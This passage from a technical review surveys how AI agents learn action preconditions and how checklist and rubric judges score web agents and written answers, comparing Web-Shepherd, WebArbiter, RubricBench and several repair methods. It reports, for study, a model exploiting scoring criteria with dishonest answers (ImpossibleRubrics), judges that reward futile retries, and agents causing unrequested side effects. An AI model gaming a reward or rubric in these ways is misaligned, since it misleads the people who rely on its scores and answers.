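Trajectory analysis also wasn't enough by itself, since the transformer version of SCALAR used the same analysis and scored 0% on Eat Plant. Zabounidis and colleagues suspect that the network has trouble connecting early actions with a reward that arrives much later, but they haven't isolated the cause.

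### Changing the recipes

A language model may know a game's usual rules but face a version with different ones. Zabounidis and colleagues tested this situation by changing one recipe at a time and measuring how often the agent collected a diamond. PPO is a standard training algorithm that uses no language model.

| Changed recipe | PPO | SCALAR, operators not updated | SCALAR, operators updated |
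|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Iron pickaxe costs 2 iron | 5.1% | 5.4% | 86.1% |
| Iron pickaxe costs 2 wood | 14.8% | 61.0% | 81.8% |
| Crafting table costs 3 wood | 32.8% | 0.7% | 86.7% |
| Iron sword costs 3 iron | 3.1% | 88.1% | 87.0% |

When the crafting table required one more wood than the operator specified, almost every attempt failed, because the table comes near the start of the chain. Trajectory analysis restored the success rate to 86.7%, but it had little effect when the changed recipe was for the sword, which the agent doesn't need to get a diamond.

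In each of these tests, the operator initially listed the right ingredient but the wrong amount. Correcting an amount is easier than adding a missing precondition such as "the door is open". Zabounidis and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown whether the method can correct errors about which things are required.

Lee and colleagues tested this harder kind of error with XENON, in a text version of Minecraft where every correctly chosen action works. They replaced one ingredient in some recipes with a different item, so the model's list now lacked a necessary item and included a useless one. The figures are the share of recipes that were right at the end. All three versions used XENON's method for choosing actions and differed only in how they corrected recipes.

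| Method for correcting recipes | Normal rules | Most ingredients replaced |
|---|---|---|
| XENON | 97% | 97% |
| Language model corrects itself | 57% | 30% |
| No correction | 53% | 13% |

Experience can therefore reveal an unlisted ingredient as well as a wrong amount. The poor result for self-correction doesn't necessarily count against SCALAR, which also has a language model make the corrections. SCALAR uses the much stronger GPT-5 and shows it how the agent succeeded, whereas the model in this test was small and saw only failed attempts at the item in question.

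XENON also did well on cooking tasks in a text game, completing all of them, compared with 75% for self-correction and 9% for the adapted DECKARD. The agent had to discover how to follow a cookbook's instructions, for example that frying a pepper means cooking it on the stove. But it began each task holding all the ingredients and tools, so the experiment didn't test steps such as opening the fridge.

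### When the agent never succeeds

These methods learn most from successes. When an attempt succeeds, all the true preconditions must have held, which narrows down what they could be. A failure shows that something went wrong but doesn't identify the cause.

An agent that never succeeds may never correct its prerequisite list. In the version of the game with weaker control software, XENON failed to learn any of the six recipes involving redstone, a Minecraft mineral. XENON borrows ingredients from recipes the agent has already used, and none of those included redstone. Its fallback, gathering a large stock of every resource, might have led the agent to redstone by chance, but the control software couldn't gather that much. With better control software, XENON learned five of the six.

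If a skill hasn't succeeded after 100 million frames, SCALAR instead has GPT-5 read the failed attempts and suggest what was missing. The correction then depends again on the language model identifying the missing prerequisite, but the model now has evidence to use. For example, it is much less likely to overlook drinking if a trajectory ends with the agent dying of thirst.

### Conditions the list can't express

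GPT-5 can add a precondition to a SCALAR operator only if the software tracks it and an existing skill produces it. In Craftax, the software tracks what the agent carries, the game's achievements, and levels such as health and thirst. In a household version, someone would have to define "the fridge door is open" as a trackable fact in advance, and could overlook it just as the language model might.

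The operator format also can't express alternatives, such as needing either a torch or daylight. Nor can it express that the agent must keep doing something, which is why survival fitted badly into Eat Plant. GPT-5 also reads a condensed trajectory, which counts the agent's actions and shows only the moments when its inventory, achievements or status changed. A condition outside those categories, such as whether a door was open, would not appear.

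A reward judge that works in ordinary language can include "eat and drink regularly while the plant grows" in its checklist without anyone defining a symbol for it. But no program can then check the item automatically, so the judge has to recognise it in the trajectory.

### Required or merely present

Even a complete record of successes leaves some doubt about what was necessary. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, state the limit exactly. Write pre(a) for the true preconditions of an action a, and s₁, …, s_K for the sets of facts that held just before each of K successes. Then

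∅ ⊆ pre(a) ⊆ s₁ ∩ s₂ ∩ … ∩ s_K

Every true precondition is among the facts common to all the successes, but some or all of those facts may be irrelevant, so the action may have no preconditions at all.

In their example, one record shows a truck driving from A to B, where a package is waiting. Based on that record alone, it could be a precondition for driving to B that the package is there. A second record, in which the truck makes the same journey while the package is elsewhere, rules this out.

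Analysing more successes helps rule out irrelevant facts if those facts vary. If an irrelevant fact holds in half of all successes, independently each time, the chance that it holds in all ten of ten successes is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If it holds in 90% of successes, the chance is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. SCALAR analyses ten successes, which Zabounidis and colleagues consider enough to separate real requirements from coincidences.

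But SCALAR's planner satisfies every item on the list before the agent begins the skill, so each item is present in every success, whether or not it is necessary. More successes of the same kind can't reveal an unnecessary item. SCALAR could correct the amounts of wood and iron because crafting uses them up, and the inventory shows how much was used. Tools aren't used up, so the inventory doesn't show whether they were needed. SCALAR's prompt instructs GPT-5 to keep a tool on the list unless a trajectory proves that the agent could do without it.

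XENON assumes, more crudely, that the best pickaxe an agent is carrying when it first mines something is the one required. If the agent has an iron pickaxe when it first mines coal, XENON will record that coal requires iron tools, although a wooden pickaxe would do.

The direct way to test whether an item is required is to remove it and try again. *ADAM* (Yu and Lu, 2024) does this in Minecraft. Its language model might guess that making planks requires a log and a crafting table. ADAM first confirms that the agent can make planks with both. It then removes the table, finds that the agent still succeeds, and deletes the table from the list. When it removes the log, every attempt fails, so the log stays. Using such tests, ADAM learned the correct requirements and obtained diamonds in a version of Minecraft with altered recipes, where the rival systems got no further than raw iron.

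The first check is essential because removing items can't fix a list that is missing one. If the model has left something out, the agent fails even with everything on the list, and ADAM has to ask the model for a new guess or collect more data. The tests also require a simulator that can restart with any chosen set of items, which isn't possible in a real kitchen.

ADAM's test also depends on how it defines success. Suppose the task is to put a heated mug in a cabinet, but an attempt counts as successful whenever the mug ends up there. The test would then delete heating from the list, along with any other non-blocking step that the success check ignores. In Minecraft and Craftax, the game determines whether the agent has obtained an item. If a reward judge determines success instead and fails to detect that the mug is cold, it would count the attempt as successful, and heating would appear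 unnecessary.

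## Web-Shepherd: scoring web agents against a generated checklist

SCALAR and XENON correct their lists by letting an agent fail many times, which does no harm in a game. On a real shopping site, a mistaken order may be final. *WEB-SHEPHERD* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a non-refundable plane ticket. A language model can write several solutions to a maths problem and let a judge pick the best one, but an agent can't try several flight bookings this way, because it would have to pay for each one. The judge therefore has to score each action before the agent carries it out, which requires a process reward.

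Web-Shepherd is a language model that writes a checklist for a web agent's task and then scores each proposed action against it. Unlike the systems in the last few sections, it is a reward judge, although Kim and colleagues used its scores only to choose actions. They left training a policy on the scores to future work because of the computing required.

### Where the training data came from

Annotators wrote tasks for 50 websites and recorded themselves completing them. The 851 tasks that passed review contain 9,473 correct actions. To collect wrong actions, the team had several language models propose actions for the same pages and kept up to five that differed from the annotator's choice, 30,960 in all. The paper reports 40,000 preference pairs, which appears to be the sum of the correct and wrong actions. Pairing each wrong action with its correct one gives about 31,000 pairs.

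An action that differs from the expert's isn't always wrong. For example, typing into a search box works whether or not the agent clicks on it first. The team wrote rules to remove such cases, but the rules look only for equivalents of the expert's action, not for useful extra steps. If the expert clicked on the search box and a model proposed closing a cookie banner, closing the banner would still count as a mistake. A mundane step therefore gets credit in the training data only where an expert took it. The team also dropped websites that blocked automated browsers, for example with a CAPTCHA, so the data contain fewer everyday obstacles than the web does.

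GPT-4o used the instruction and the expert's recording to write a checklist for each of the 851 tasks. These were too few for training, so GPT-4o wrote more for other instructions, bringing the total to about 3,600. It therefore wrote at least three quarters of the checklists without one of these recordings to show what the task required.

### What goes on a checklist

The checklists are coarse on purpose. Applying filter A and applying filter B become a single item, "filtering", so that the list doesn't depend on one website or one order of actions. Hard tasks have four or five items, although the experts typically needed about 20 actions to complete them. For comparison, Kim and colleagues also had general-purpose models write checklists, with instructions to use at most five items and leave out minor steps such as scrolling.

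The checklist items that the paper describes in words include filtering results, opening a particular forum, and going to a product page or its customer reviews. The last two come from a checklist that was faulty because the website had no such pages. None of the items involves logging in, dismissing a pop-up, confirming that a product is available or checking that an option took effect. These are only a few examples, but a request for "key milestones" would discourage a model from listing most steps of this second kind.

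GPT-4o also rated the checklists from 1 to 5 by comparing them with reference checklists. Lists from every source scored lower for covering the key steps than for containing only valid ones. Web-Shepherd's 8-billion-parameter version, for example, scored 3.68 for coverage and 4.07 for validity. This fits the earlier finding that models omit more than they invent. But the ratings would barely reflect missing mundane steps. A separate rating for level of detail penalised lists that were too fine-grained, so adding "close the pop-up" might well have lowered a list's score.

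Scrolling can be a blocking step, because the agent can act only on what is visible and the save button may be further down the page. One of the three most frequent errors that Kim and colleagues found was giving a low score to a scroll that would have revealed what the agent needed. This is the same error as in the closed-fridge example, but made by a real reward judge. In one case, the agent clicked on something else instead of scrolling down to the save button.

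### How the checklist becomes a number

Web-Shepherd receives the instruction, the checklist, the current page, the earlier actions and the proposed action. It writes a paragraph of feedback and then labels each item "Yes", "In Progress" or "No". The score uses the probabilities of these labels:

r = (1/K) Σₖ (1/L) Σₗ [ Pₖₗ(Yes) + 0.5 × Pₖₗ(In Progress) ]

L is the number of items, and K is the number of times the model repeats the evaluation, normally five. The published formula does not divide by K, although the text describes the result as an average. The ranking of the actions is the same either way.

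Using the labels themselves would produce many ties, because a four-item checklist allows only nine different scores. The 8-billion-parameter model ranked the correct action first at every step in 14.8% of tasks using labels from a single evaluation, and in 63.7% using probabilities from five evaluations.

Suppose a user wants running shoes in size 42. The agent has found the shoes and clicked "42", but the click didn't register and the page still shows size 41. The agent could now add the shoes to the basket or select the size again. The judge overlooks the displayed size and relies on the record of earlier clicks. The numbers below are invented, and K is 1.

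| Checklist item | Add to basket | Select size 42 again |
|---|---|---|
| Find the shoes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Choose size 42 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Add the shoes to the basket | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Pay | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| **Average of four items** | **0.71** | **0.50** |
| The page shows size 42 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| **Average of five items** | **0.57** | **0.56** |

The 0.85 comes from a probability of 0.7 for "Yes" and 0.3 for "In Progress". With a four-item checklist, the agent puts the wrong size in the basket. Adding the missing precondition as a fifth item almost corrects the choice, but the agent still picks the wrong action. An average treats a violated precondition as one lost item out of five, even though it makes the whole purchase wrong. Subtracting a fixed penalty for any violation, as Shi and colleagues do in their planning reward, would favour selecting the size again.

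### With and without a checklist

Kim and colleagues built a test called WebRewardBench from 776 steps in 220 tasks. At each step, the judge scores one correct action and four wrong ones. The researchers tried judges with no checklist, a generated checklist and a reference checklist. The table gives the percentage of steps at which the correct action scored highest, averaged across the paper's four test sets and weighted by their size.

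| Judge | No checklist | Generated checklist | Reference checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 31 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 32 | 36 | 51 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 25 | 28 | 35 |
| Web-Shepherd, 3 billion parameters | – | 76 | 80 |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | – | 79 | 85 |

The checklist helped every general-purpose judge, but much of the gain depended on being given a good one. GPT-4o improved by 19 points with the reference checklist but only about 5 with a generated one. If the reference checklists drew on the experts' solutions, as the original training checklists did, they may have revealed part of the answer.

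The scoring method changed too. Without a checklist, the judges rated each action as a whole from 1 to 5, which probably led to more ties. That may be why GPT-4o-mini did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. Some of the improvement may come from a finer scale rather than the checklist's content.

Training made a much larger difference than the checklist. With the same reference lists, the larger Web-Shepherd beat GPT-4o by 34 points. Kim and colleagues report that accuracy also fell substantially when they trained the smaller version without checklists. The paper's headline comparison, 85% for Web-Shepherd against 5% for GPT-4o-mini, exaggerates the effect of training because only Web-Shepherd had a checklist. GPT-4o-mini reached 15% when given one. These percentages are the share of WebArena tasks in which the judge was right at every step. They are multiples of 5, which implies only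 about 20 tasks.

WebArena-lite tests whether better scores lead to more completed tasks. It has 165 tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop and a forum. At each step, the agent proposes five actions and carries out the one the judge scores highest.

| Judge | GPT-4o-mini as the agent | GPT-4o as the agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, no checklist | 15.8% | not reported |
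| GPT-4o-mini, with checklist | 24.2% | 26.7% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | 34.6% | 39.4% |

Adding a checklist raised success with the GPT-4o-mini judge from 15.8% to 24.2%, but that only matched the agent's success rate without a judge. The GPT-4o agent did worse with this judge than without one, even when the judge had the checklist. Success rose above the no-judge level with Web-Shepherd, which combines a checklist with special training.

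### WebArbiter's objection

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) make the main criticism of this approach in *WebArbiter*. They argue that checklist judges match actions against a fixed template, so they fail when a page's layout or meaning changes. They add that these judges often accept actions that are only superficially correct, much like the judge in the shoe example.

Their own judge, WebArbiter, compares two proposed actions at a time. It first writes principles for that decision, based on the instruction and the current page, then checks both actions against them and names the better one. The team used OpenAI's o3 to write example justifications for 10,000 training pairs from Web-Shepherd's dataset. They used the other 20,000 or so for reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct verdicts.

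For mundane steps, the important difference is when each judge writes its criteria. Web-Shepherd writes its checklist from the instruction and the starting address, before the agent meets any obstacles. WebArbiter writes its principles during the task, so it can include one about a pop-up that is covering a button. But nobody has tested whether it does, and the example principles Zhang and colleagues give, such as clarity, correctness and progress, are very general.

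The judges' test set, WebPRMBench, contains 1,150 steps from four sources. Each figure is the percentage of steps at which the judge preferred the correct action to all four wrong ones.

| Judge | Mind2Web | WebArena | AssistantBench | WorkArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArbiter, 7 billion parameters | 89.5 | 68.7 | 70.0 | 70.2 |
| GPT-5 | 62.4 | 71.6 | 63.3 | 64.6 |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | 73.7 | 43.9 | 30.0 | 25.5 |

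WebArbiter's average score across the four sources is 9.1 points higher than GPT-5's and 31 points higher than Web-Shepherd's. However, *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* (2026) notes that the Mind2Web part overlaps with WebArbiter's training data. Without that part, the average lead over GPT-5 shrinks to about 3 points.

The lead over Web-Shepherd grows when Mind2Web is left out, which supports the criticism that Web-Shepherd is brittle. On the WorkArena tasks, which involve office software, it barely beat guessing. Its result on WebArena is harder to explain, because Kim and colleagues had reported 94% on WebArena steps with generated checklists. Their test had only 69 such steps, while WebPRMBench has 201 and takes its correct actions from successful runs by AI agents. Either the earlier test was unusually easy or Web-Shepherd doesn't generalize well to new data.

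WebArbiter also did better than Web-Shepherd on WebArena-lite. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the average success rate across the five websites, weighted equally, was 40.5% for WebArbiter and 34.3% for Web-Shepherd. With GPT-4o, the rates were 47.0% and 40.7%. Zhang and colleagues copied Web-Shepherd's results from the original paper instead of running it again, and the percentages imply that the two judges were tested on slightly different sets of tasks. For instance, Web-Shepherd's figures imply 31 map tasks, but no whole number of successes out of 31 gives WebArbiter's 38.46%.

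### In defence of checklists

WebArbiter differs from Web-Shepherd in its base model, reasoning examples, reinforcement learning and use of direct comparisons, so its lead doesn't show that the checklist was at fault. When Zhang and colleagues removed the principles from WebArbiter but kept the written reasoning and reinforcement learning, average accuracy fell from 74.6% to 55.2%. A principle written for one step serves much the same purpose as a checklist item, so this result favours writing criteria down and perhaps updating them as the page changes.

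Checklists were also competitive on routine tasks. On the website for managing an online shop's content, Web-Shepherd beat WebArbiter by 45.7% to 42.9% with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, and the two tied with GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the standard patterns such tasks follow. Household chores are often routine too, but checklists for them would still need to include the ordinary steps.

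WebArbiter's advantage may also depend on how it was trained. In *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences*, a version trained on 10,000 examples with a different base model reached 32.9% and 38.2% on WebArena-lite with the two agents, slightly below Web-Shepherd in both cases.

Another option is to give the judge a prediction of what an action will do. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) does this with a world model, which predicts the page state that would follow the action. Its judge was trained only to pick the better action, without a checklist or written reasoning, yet it beat Web-Shepherd on WebPRMBench and was competitive with WebArbiter. Such predictions could help with scrolling, where Web-Shepherd failed to predict what the next screen would show.

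Stronger judges may need checklists less. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested 14 fast decision models, including Jev, as judges of written answers. On an instruction-following test, scoring each answer against a checklist instead of comparing the answers directly raised the accuracy of four weaker models by 8 to 17 points. For the five strongest models, it gave a significant improvement in only one case. The tests used chat answers and model-written criteria, which may differ in quality from human-written ones, so the result may not hold for agents.

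### Side effects and futile retries

A checklist of milestones covers what an agent should achieve, but not what it should avoid. If an agent bought the right shoes but also signed the user up for a newsletter, it would complete every item and get the same score as an agent that only bought the shoes. Such side effects resemble skipped non-blocking steps, because neither stops the agent from reaching the end of the task.

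Subramanian tested whether judges notice side effects when asked directly, without a checklist. The test used 292 trajectories from AgentRewardBench, in which experts had marked whether a web agent succeeded, caused unintended side effects or repeated actions unnecessarily. The table shows results for the four generative judges, which are ordinary language models that answer in text. The last two columns give F1 scores.

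| Judge | Precision on success | Recall on success | Side effects | Looping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.9 | 34.8 | 34.0 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 77.3 | 63.0 | 29.3 | 87.5 |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 81.1 | 65.2 | 26.7 | 88.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 89.3 | 54.3 | 30.0 | 89.6 |

The judges detected looping well and side effects poorly. Only 19 trajectories contained a side effect, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the gap between the two is very wide. A judge that flagged every trajectory would score about 12% on side effects. Looping is easy to spot because the record shows the same action repeatedly. A side effect is a change that the instruction never mentions. The judges also saw the text of only the final page, so some side effects may have left little evidence in their input.

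The success columns show a different problem from the one Zhang and colleagues describe. These judges rarely credited failed attempts but rejected between a third and two thirds of successful ones. An agent trained on their verdicts would often get no reward for doing the task correctly.

A judge may notice a loop without marking the agent down for it. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose the better of two trajectories by agents using software tools. In 361 of the pairs, something went wrong during the task, such as a tool returning an error. The best judge chose correctly about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wang and colleagues found that judges tended to reward retrying, even when the agent repeated exactly the call that had just failed, but didn't report how often this happened. When the tools were irrelevant to the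 task, judges also tended to prefer agents that made unnecessary calls over agents that answered directly. Training on such scores could teach an agent to make useless calls.

The two studies used different data and models, but the contrast suggests that a judge can recognise repetition when asked about it and still overlook it in an overall verdict. Asking about side effects and looping before asking about success might help. Subramanian's judges returned all three answers together, so the results don't show whether that order would make the verdict on success more accurate.

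## RubricBench: comparing criteria written by models with criteria written by people

GPT-4o judged web actions much better with a reference checklist than with a generated one, so the omissions in generated lists matter. *RubricBench* (March 2026), by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, compares criteria written by models with those written by people. It is the closest test so far of whether a judge can write down a request's unstated requirements.

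RubricBench contains 1,147 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same request, and a label marks the one people prefer. The requests cover general chat, coding, science and maths, instruction-following and safety. The team took the pairs from existing datasets and kept those likely to mislead a judge, for example because the worse answer is at least 1.5 times as long, has better formatting or sounds more confident. Experts then wrote between 2 and 10 yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers. Two annotators worked independently, and a senior reviewer kept only the criteria they agreed on.

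The experts also wrote criteria for what a request implies. A walking tour for elderly people, for instance, needs rest breaks and accessible routes, even if the request doesn't mention them. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) has a separate category for such criteria, which cover things that users expect but don't state.

### Accuracy with and without a list

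Each model judged the pairs without a list of criteria, with a list it had written from the request, and with the experts' list. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Judge | No list | Own list | Experts' list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
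| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

For the last five judges, writing a list of criteria first added only 1.6 to 4.4 points. DeepSeek-v3.2 gained 19 points, but it started well below chance. Replacing a judge's own list with the experts' list added another 22 to 28 points, and the stronger models gained about as much from this as GPT-4o-mini did.

The gap was widest on the roughly 80 safety pairs, where Gemini-3-Flash chose correctly 25% of the time with its own criteria and 91% with the experts'. In one example, the request was for content that a model should refuse to write. The model's criteria required the requested details, so the refusal lost.

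Generating more criteria didn't help. Going from 4 to 32 lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 48.0% to 46.8% and left Gemini-3-Flash at about 57%. Having the models revise their lists changed accuracy by a point or less. By contrast, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with just two criteria picked at random from the experts' list. Similarly, when people wrote longer captions in the experiment by Kamath and colleagues, they mostly added more of what they already mentioned.

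### What the models' lists miss

Zhang and colleagues compare the lists using two measures:

rubric recall = experts' criteria that the model's list matches / all the experts' criteria

hallucination rate = model's criteria that match none of the experts' / all the model's criteria

Suppose the request is for a one-day walking tour for elderly visitors, and each list has five items. The lists below are invented.

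| Experts' list | Model's list |
|---|---|
| Fits into one day | Fits into one day |
| Visits the main sights | Visits the main sights |
| Includes rest breaks | Gives the history of each sight |
| Avoids stairs and steep streets | Recommends a restaurant |
| Passes public toilets | Has a heading for each stop |

The model's list matches two of the experts' five criteria, so recall is 40%. Three of the model's five criteria match none of the experts', so the hallucination rate is 60%. A tour that takes the group up 300 steps with no bench could get full marks on the model's list.

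In RubricBench, recall ranged from 26% to 54% across five methods of generating lists of criteria, and the hallucination rate ranged from 54% to 76%. The methods that wrote 13 to 15 criteria had higher recall than those that wrote 4 to 6. The best method, CheckEval, starts from broad criteria that people wrote.

Precision, which is 1 minus the hallucination rate, was also low on RubricBench. If the models had only left out some of the experts' criteria, precision would have been high. Instead, most of the criteria they wrote differed from the experts', which raises the question of whether those criteria were wrong.

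"Hallucination" is a harsh name for the unmatched criteria. The language model matched two criteria only if they would accept and reject the same answers. If the list above had included "suits elderly visitors", it would not have matched "includes rest breaks", because it is broader, but a careful judge might still have used it to mark down the tour with 300 steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated a sample of criteria and judged only 17.9% of the models' criteria irrelevant to the request, compared with 10.1% of the experts'. Most of the unmatched criteria are therefore probably reasonable, but don't identify the better answer.

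Recall can also be low because of what the experts' lists contain. *FinAutoRubric* (2026), which generates criteria for judging financial research, notes that the experts' lists in one benchmark include many facts that the questions don't ask for.

The best evidence that the models' lists are worse comes from a test on 100 of the pairs, which doesn't depend on matching. Two people and Gemini each judged the answers both with the experts' lists and with lists Gemini wrote.

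| Who judged | Experts' list | Gemini's list |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Replacing the human-written list of criteria with Gemini's lowered scores by about 30 points, whether people or Gemini did the judging, while replacing human judges with Gemini lowered them by only 7 to 9. The human judges had to follow the list they were given, so they couldn't use common sense to make up for missing criteria.

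### An impossible request

One request in RubricBench asks for Java code that converts SQL queries to MongoDB queries and handles "all the cases". SQL is the standard language for querying tables, but MongoDB stores documents and has its own way of writing queries, so a converter that handles every case isn't realistic.

The experts' list required the answer to admit this, say which queries the code would support, and implement only those. The model's list treated "all cases" as a requirement to meet. It also required a particular software library and programming pattern, neither of which the user had mentioned.

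One answer offered a partial converter and presented it as complete. The other explained that full coverage was impossible and proposed code for a limited set of queries. People preferred the second answer, but the judge using the model's list of criteria preferred the first because the second failed the requirement to be complete.

In a second case, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The experts' list required the answer to ask for the rate, while the model's list checked the arithmetic. The judge therefore preferred an answer that made up a rate of 3% to one that asked. Knowing the rate is a precondition of the calculation, but asking for it is a non-blocking step, because a language model can invent a number and carry on. Of the cases in RubricBench, this is the most similar to the example of the mug that is put in the cabinet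 without being heated.

In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness on 150 questions that the supplied evidence can't settle. Eleven models wrote scoring criteria, and another model tried to exploit them. A dishonest answer scored at least as high as an honest one in 8% to 26% of cases, depending on which model had written the criteria. These rates depend heavily on how the checker decides what counts as dishonest. On 45 harder questions, changing only the checker moved the rate for one model's criteria from 33% to 76%.

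### Errors that remain with the experts' list

Even with the experts' criteria, the best judges were wrong about 15% of the time. Some of the pairs they got wrong may have no clear winner, but Zhang and colleagues also found judges misusing correct lists of criteria.

One list of criteria required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one answer failed this requirement, then chose it anyway for its better explanation. Another request was for a screenplay about a real American football quarterback. The judge found that neither answer met the requirement for a real player from the professional league. It picked the answer with more items ticked, even though that answer's quarterback was fictional. In a third case, both answers satisfied every item, so the judge invented a new criterion to separate them.

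The first two errors resemble the averaging problem in the shoe-shopping example, where putting the wrong size in the basket failed only one checklist item out of five. Writing a requirement down doesn't make the judge treat it as essential. When judging a robot's chores, a judge could have "the mug is hot" on its list and still prefer a neat delivery of a cold mug.

### How much the gap can tell us

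The choice of pairs probably widened the gap. One filter kept pairs where judge models had made at least two reasoning errors, and a model that reasons badly about an answer may also write poor criteria for it. This selection also partly explains the low scores without a list, but those scores depend on the set-up too. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, ran GPT-4o-mini on the same pairs without a list and got 56.1% instead of 40.2%. Across their five judges, average accuracy was 57.4% without a list and 57.3% with the judge's own list, so even the small benefit of self-written lists may not be reliable.

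On three broader benchmarks that were not filtered this way, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% without a list and 78.5% with one it wrote itself. A self-written list can therefore make a good judge worse on ordinary pairs. These benchmarks have no expert lists, so they can't be used to measure the gap between self-written and human criteria.

The experts' lists also have an advantage because people chose the preferred answers, and the two groups may share tastes that have little to do with doing the task well. Shared taste can't explain the whole gap, because the experts' lists also helped on technical questions, where correctness matters more than taste. They raised DeepSeek-v3.2's accuracy from 59% to 93% on coding and from 56% to 89% on science and maths. However, an expert who writes criteria for a technical question may also know the answer, which is a different advantage from remembering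 unstated requirements.

The biggest assumption is that results about written answers also apply to agents. Judging an answer about savings doesn't involve physical preconditions, such as opening a fridge before taking something out, and the recall figures combine stated and unstated requirements. Reporting bias doesn't obviously explain the omissions either. When a model fails to require that an answer admit a task is impossible, the missing requirement isn't a step too ordinary to write about. RubricBench shows that judges often fail to write down the requirements that decide which answer is better. The household tests of precondition recall are more direct evidence about physical steps, although the models in those tests weren't judging anything.

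### Four attempts at repair

In 2026, researchers tried four ways of improving model-generated lists of criteria. Three use information from outside the judge: people's preferences between answers, criteria people wrote for similar requests, or the true outcomes of an agent's attempts. The fourth, RubricArmor, relies entirely on language models.

Support Vector Rubrics comes closest to the experts' results on RubricBench. Sun and colleagues start with about 36,600 pairs of answers from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. A language model compares the preferred answer in each pair with the rejected one and proposes criteria that tell them apart. The system learns how much weight to give each criterion and which criteria suit which requests. It then finds the pairs it still gets wrong or only just gets right, has a language model write more answers that are plausible but worse, and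 adds criteria to catch them. After three rounds, the bank contains 1,024 criteria, from which the system picks six for each new request.

To compare two answers, it computes

F = Σᵢ αᵢ wᵢ zᵢ

where αᵢ is the relevance of criterion i to the request and wᵢ is its learned weight. The term zᵢ is 1 if only the first answer passes, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise, plus or minus 0.25 for whichever answer the judge considers better on that criterion. The first answer wins if F is positive.

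Suppose one walking tour has rest breaks but no headings, and another has headings but no rest breaks. If "suits the people it is for" has relevance 0.8 and weight 2, and "uses clear headings" has relevance 0.2 and weight 0.5, then F = 0.8 × 2 × 1.25 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 1.25 = 1.875. The tour with breaks wins easily, whereas counting the criteria each tour passes would give a tie.

With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, accuracy was 59.0% using its own lists of criteria, 82.8% using the bank and 83.1% using the experts' lists. Giving the criteria chosen from the bank equal weight lowered accuracy from 82.8% to 64.3%, the largest drop from any change the team tested. Much of the improvement therefore came from learning which criteria matter, not just from writing better ones.

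It's less clear how far this would carry over to other tasks, because HelpSteer3 also supplied some of RubricBench's pairs. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared long runs of words with the tests, but the system may still have learned the same annotators' habits. On the three broader benchmarks, the bank raised average accuracy only from 87.0% to 87.2%, although there was less room to improve.

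The bank and the experts' lists led to different verdicts on 26.8% of the pairs, and each was right on about half of those. A good list therefore doesn't have to match the experts'. But the bank lacked some very basic criteria. It had none for whether the answer had done the task, so when a user asked for a polished version of a self-introduction, a tidy list of suggestions beat the rewritten text. It also had none for asking the user when necessary information was missing.

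*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) gives the model examples instead of preferences. Before writing criteria for a health question, the model receives the lists that physicians wrote for 20 similar questions. With these examples, the share of the physicians' criteria missing from the model's list fell from 56% to 41%, and the share of the model's criteria that matched none of the physicians' fell from 56% to 42%. The model's lists became somewhat more repetitive. The rank correlation between scores based on the model's lists and scores based on the physicians' lists rose from 0.43 to 0.55. With randomly chosen examples it rose only to 0.47, so most of the gain depended on the examples being similar.

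One of the questions comes from someone in labour at a rural health post without a surgical unit. Without examples, the model wrote mostly general criteria about urgency and transfer to a hospital. It added monitoring the mother and baby while they wait and having supplies ready for the journey when it was given examples. Of the four repairs, this one most clearly adds ordinary practical steps to a list. The repair depends on somebody having written good criteria for similar situations, which few people have done for household chores.

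In *Rubric Armor* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues have one language model write a bad answer that still satisfies every criterion on a list. A second model confirms the defect, and a third revises the list until the bad answer loses marks. For a question about the capital of France, the original list checked only that the answer was Paris, so an answer that placed Paris in Asia got full marks until the third model revised the list.

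After up to seven rounds of this, average accuracy on nine sets of answer pairs from other benchmarks rose from 70.1% to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best other method, while the lists hardly grew. When the attacking model only described possible defects without writing an answer, accuracy reached 71.7%, so asking a model to criticise its own list helped little. Constructing a concrete failure seems to bring out knowledge that the model has but doesn't use when it writes the list. For a robot, the attacking model would have to come up with a failure such as bringing Anna her juice but leaving the fridge open.

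Yang and colleagues also trained models on the resulting scores. In a standard chat test that corrects for length, a small Qwen model's win rate rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 18.2% when it trained on scores from ordinary generated lists. This is evidence that a better list can produce a better model, though only for written answers.

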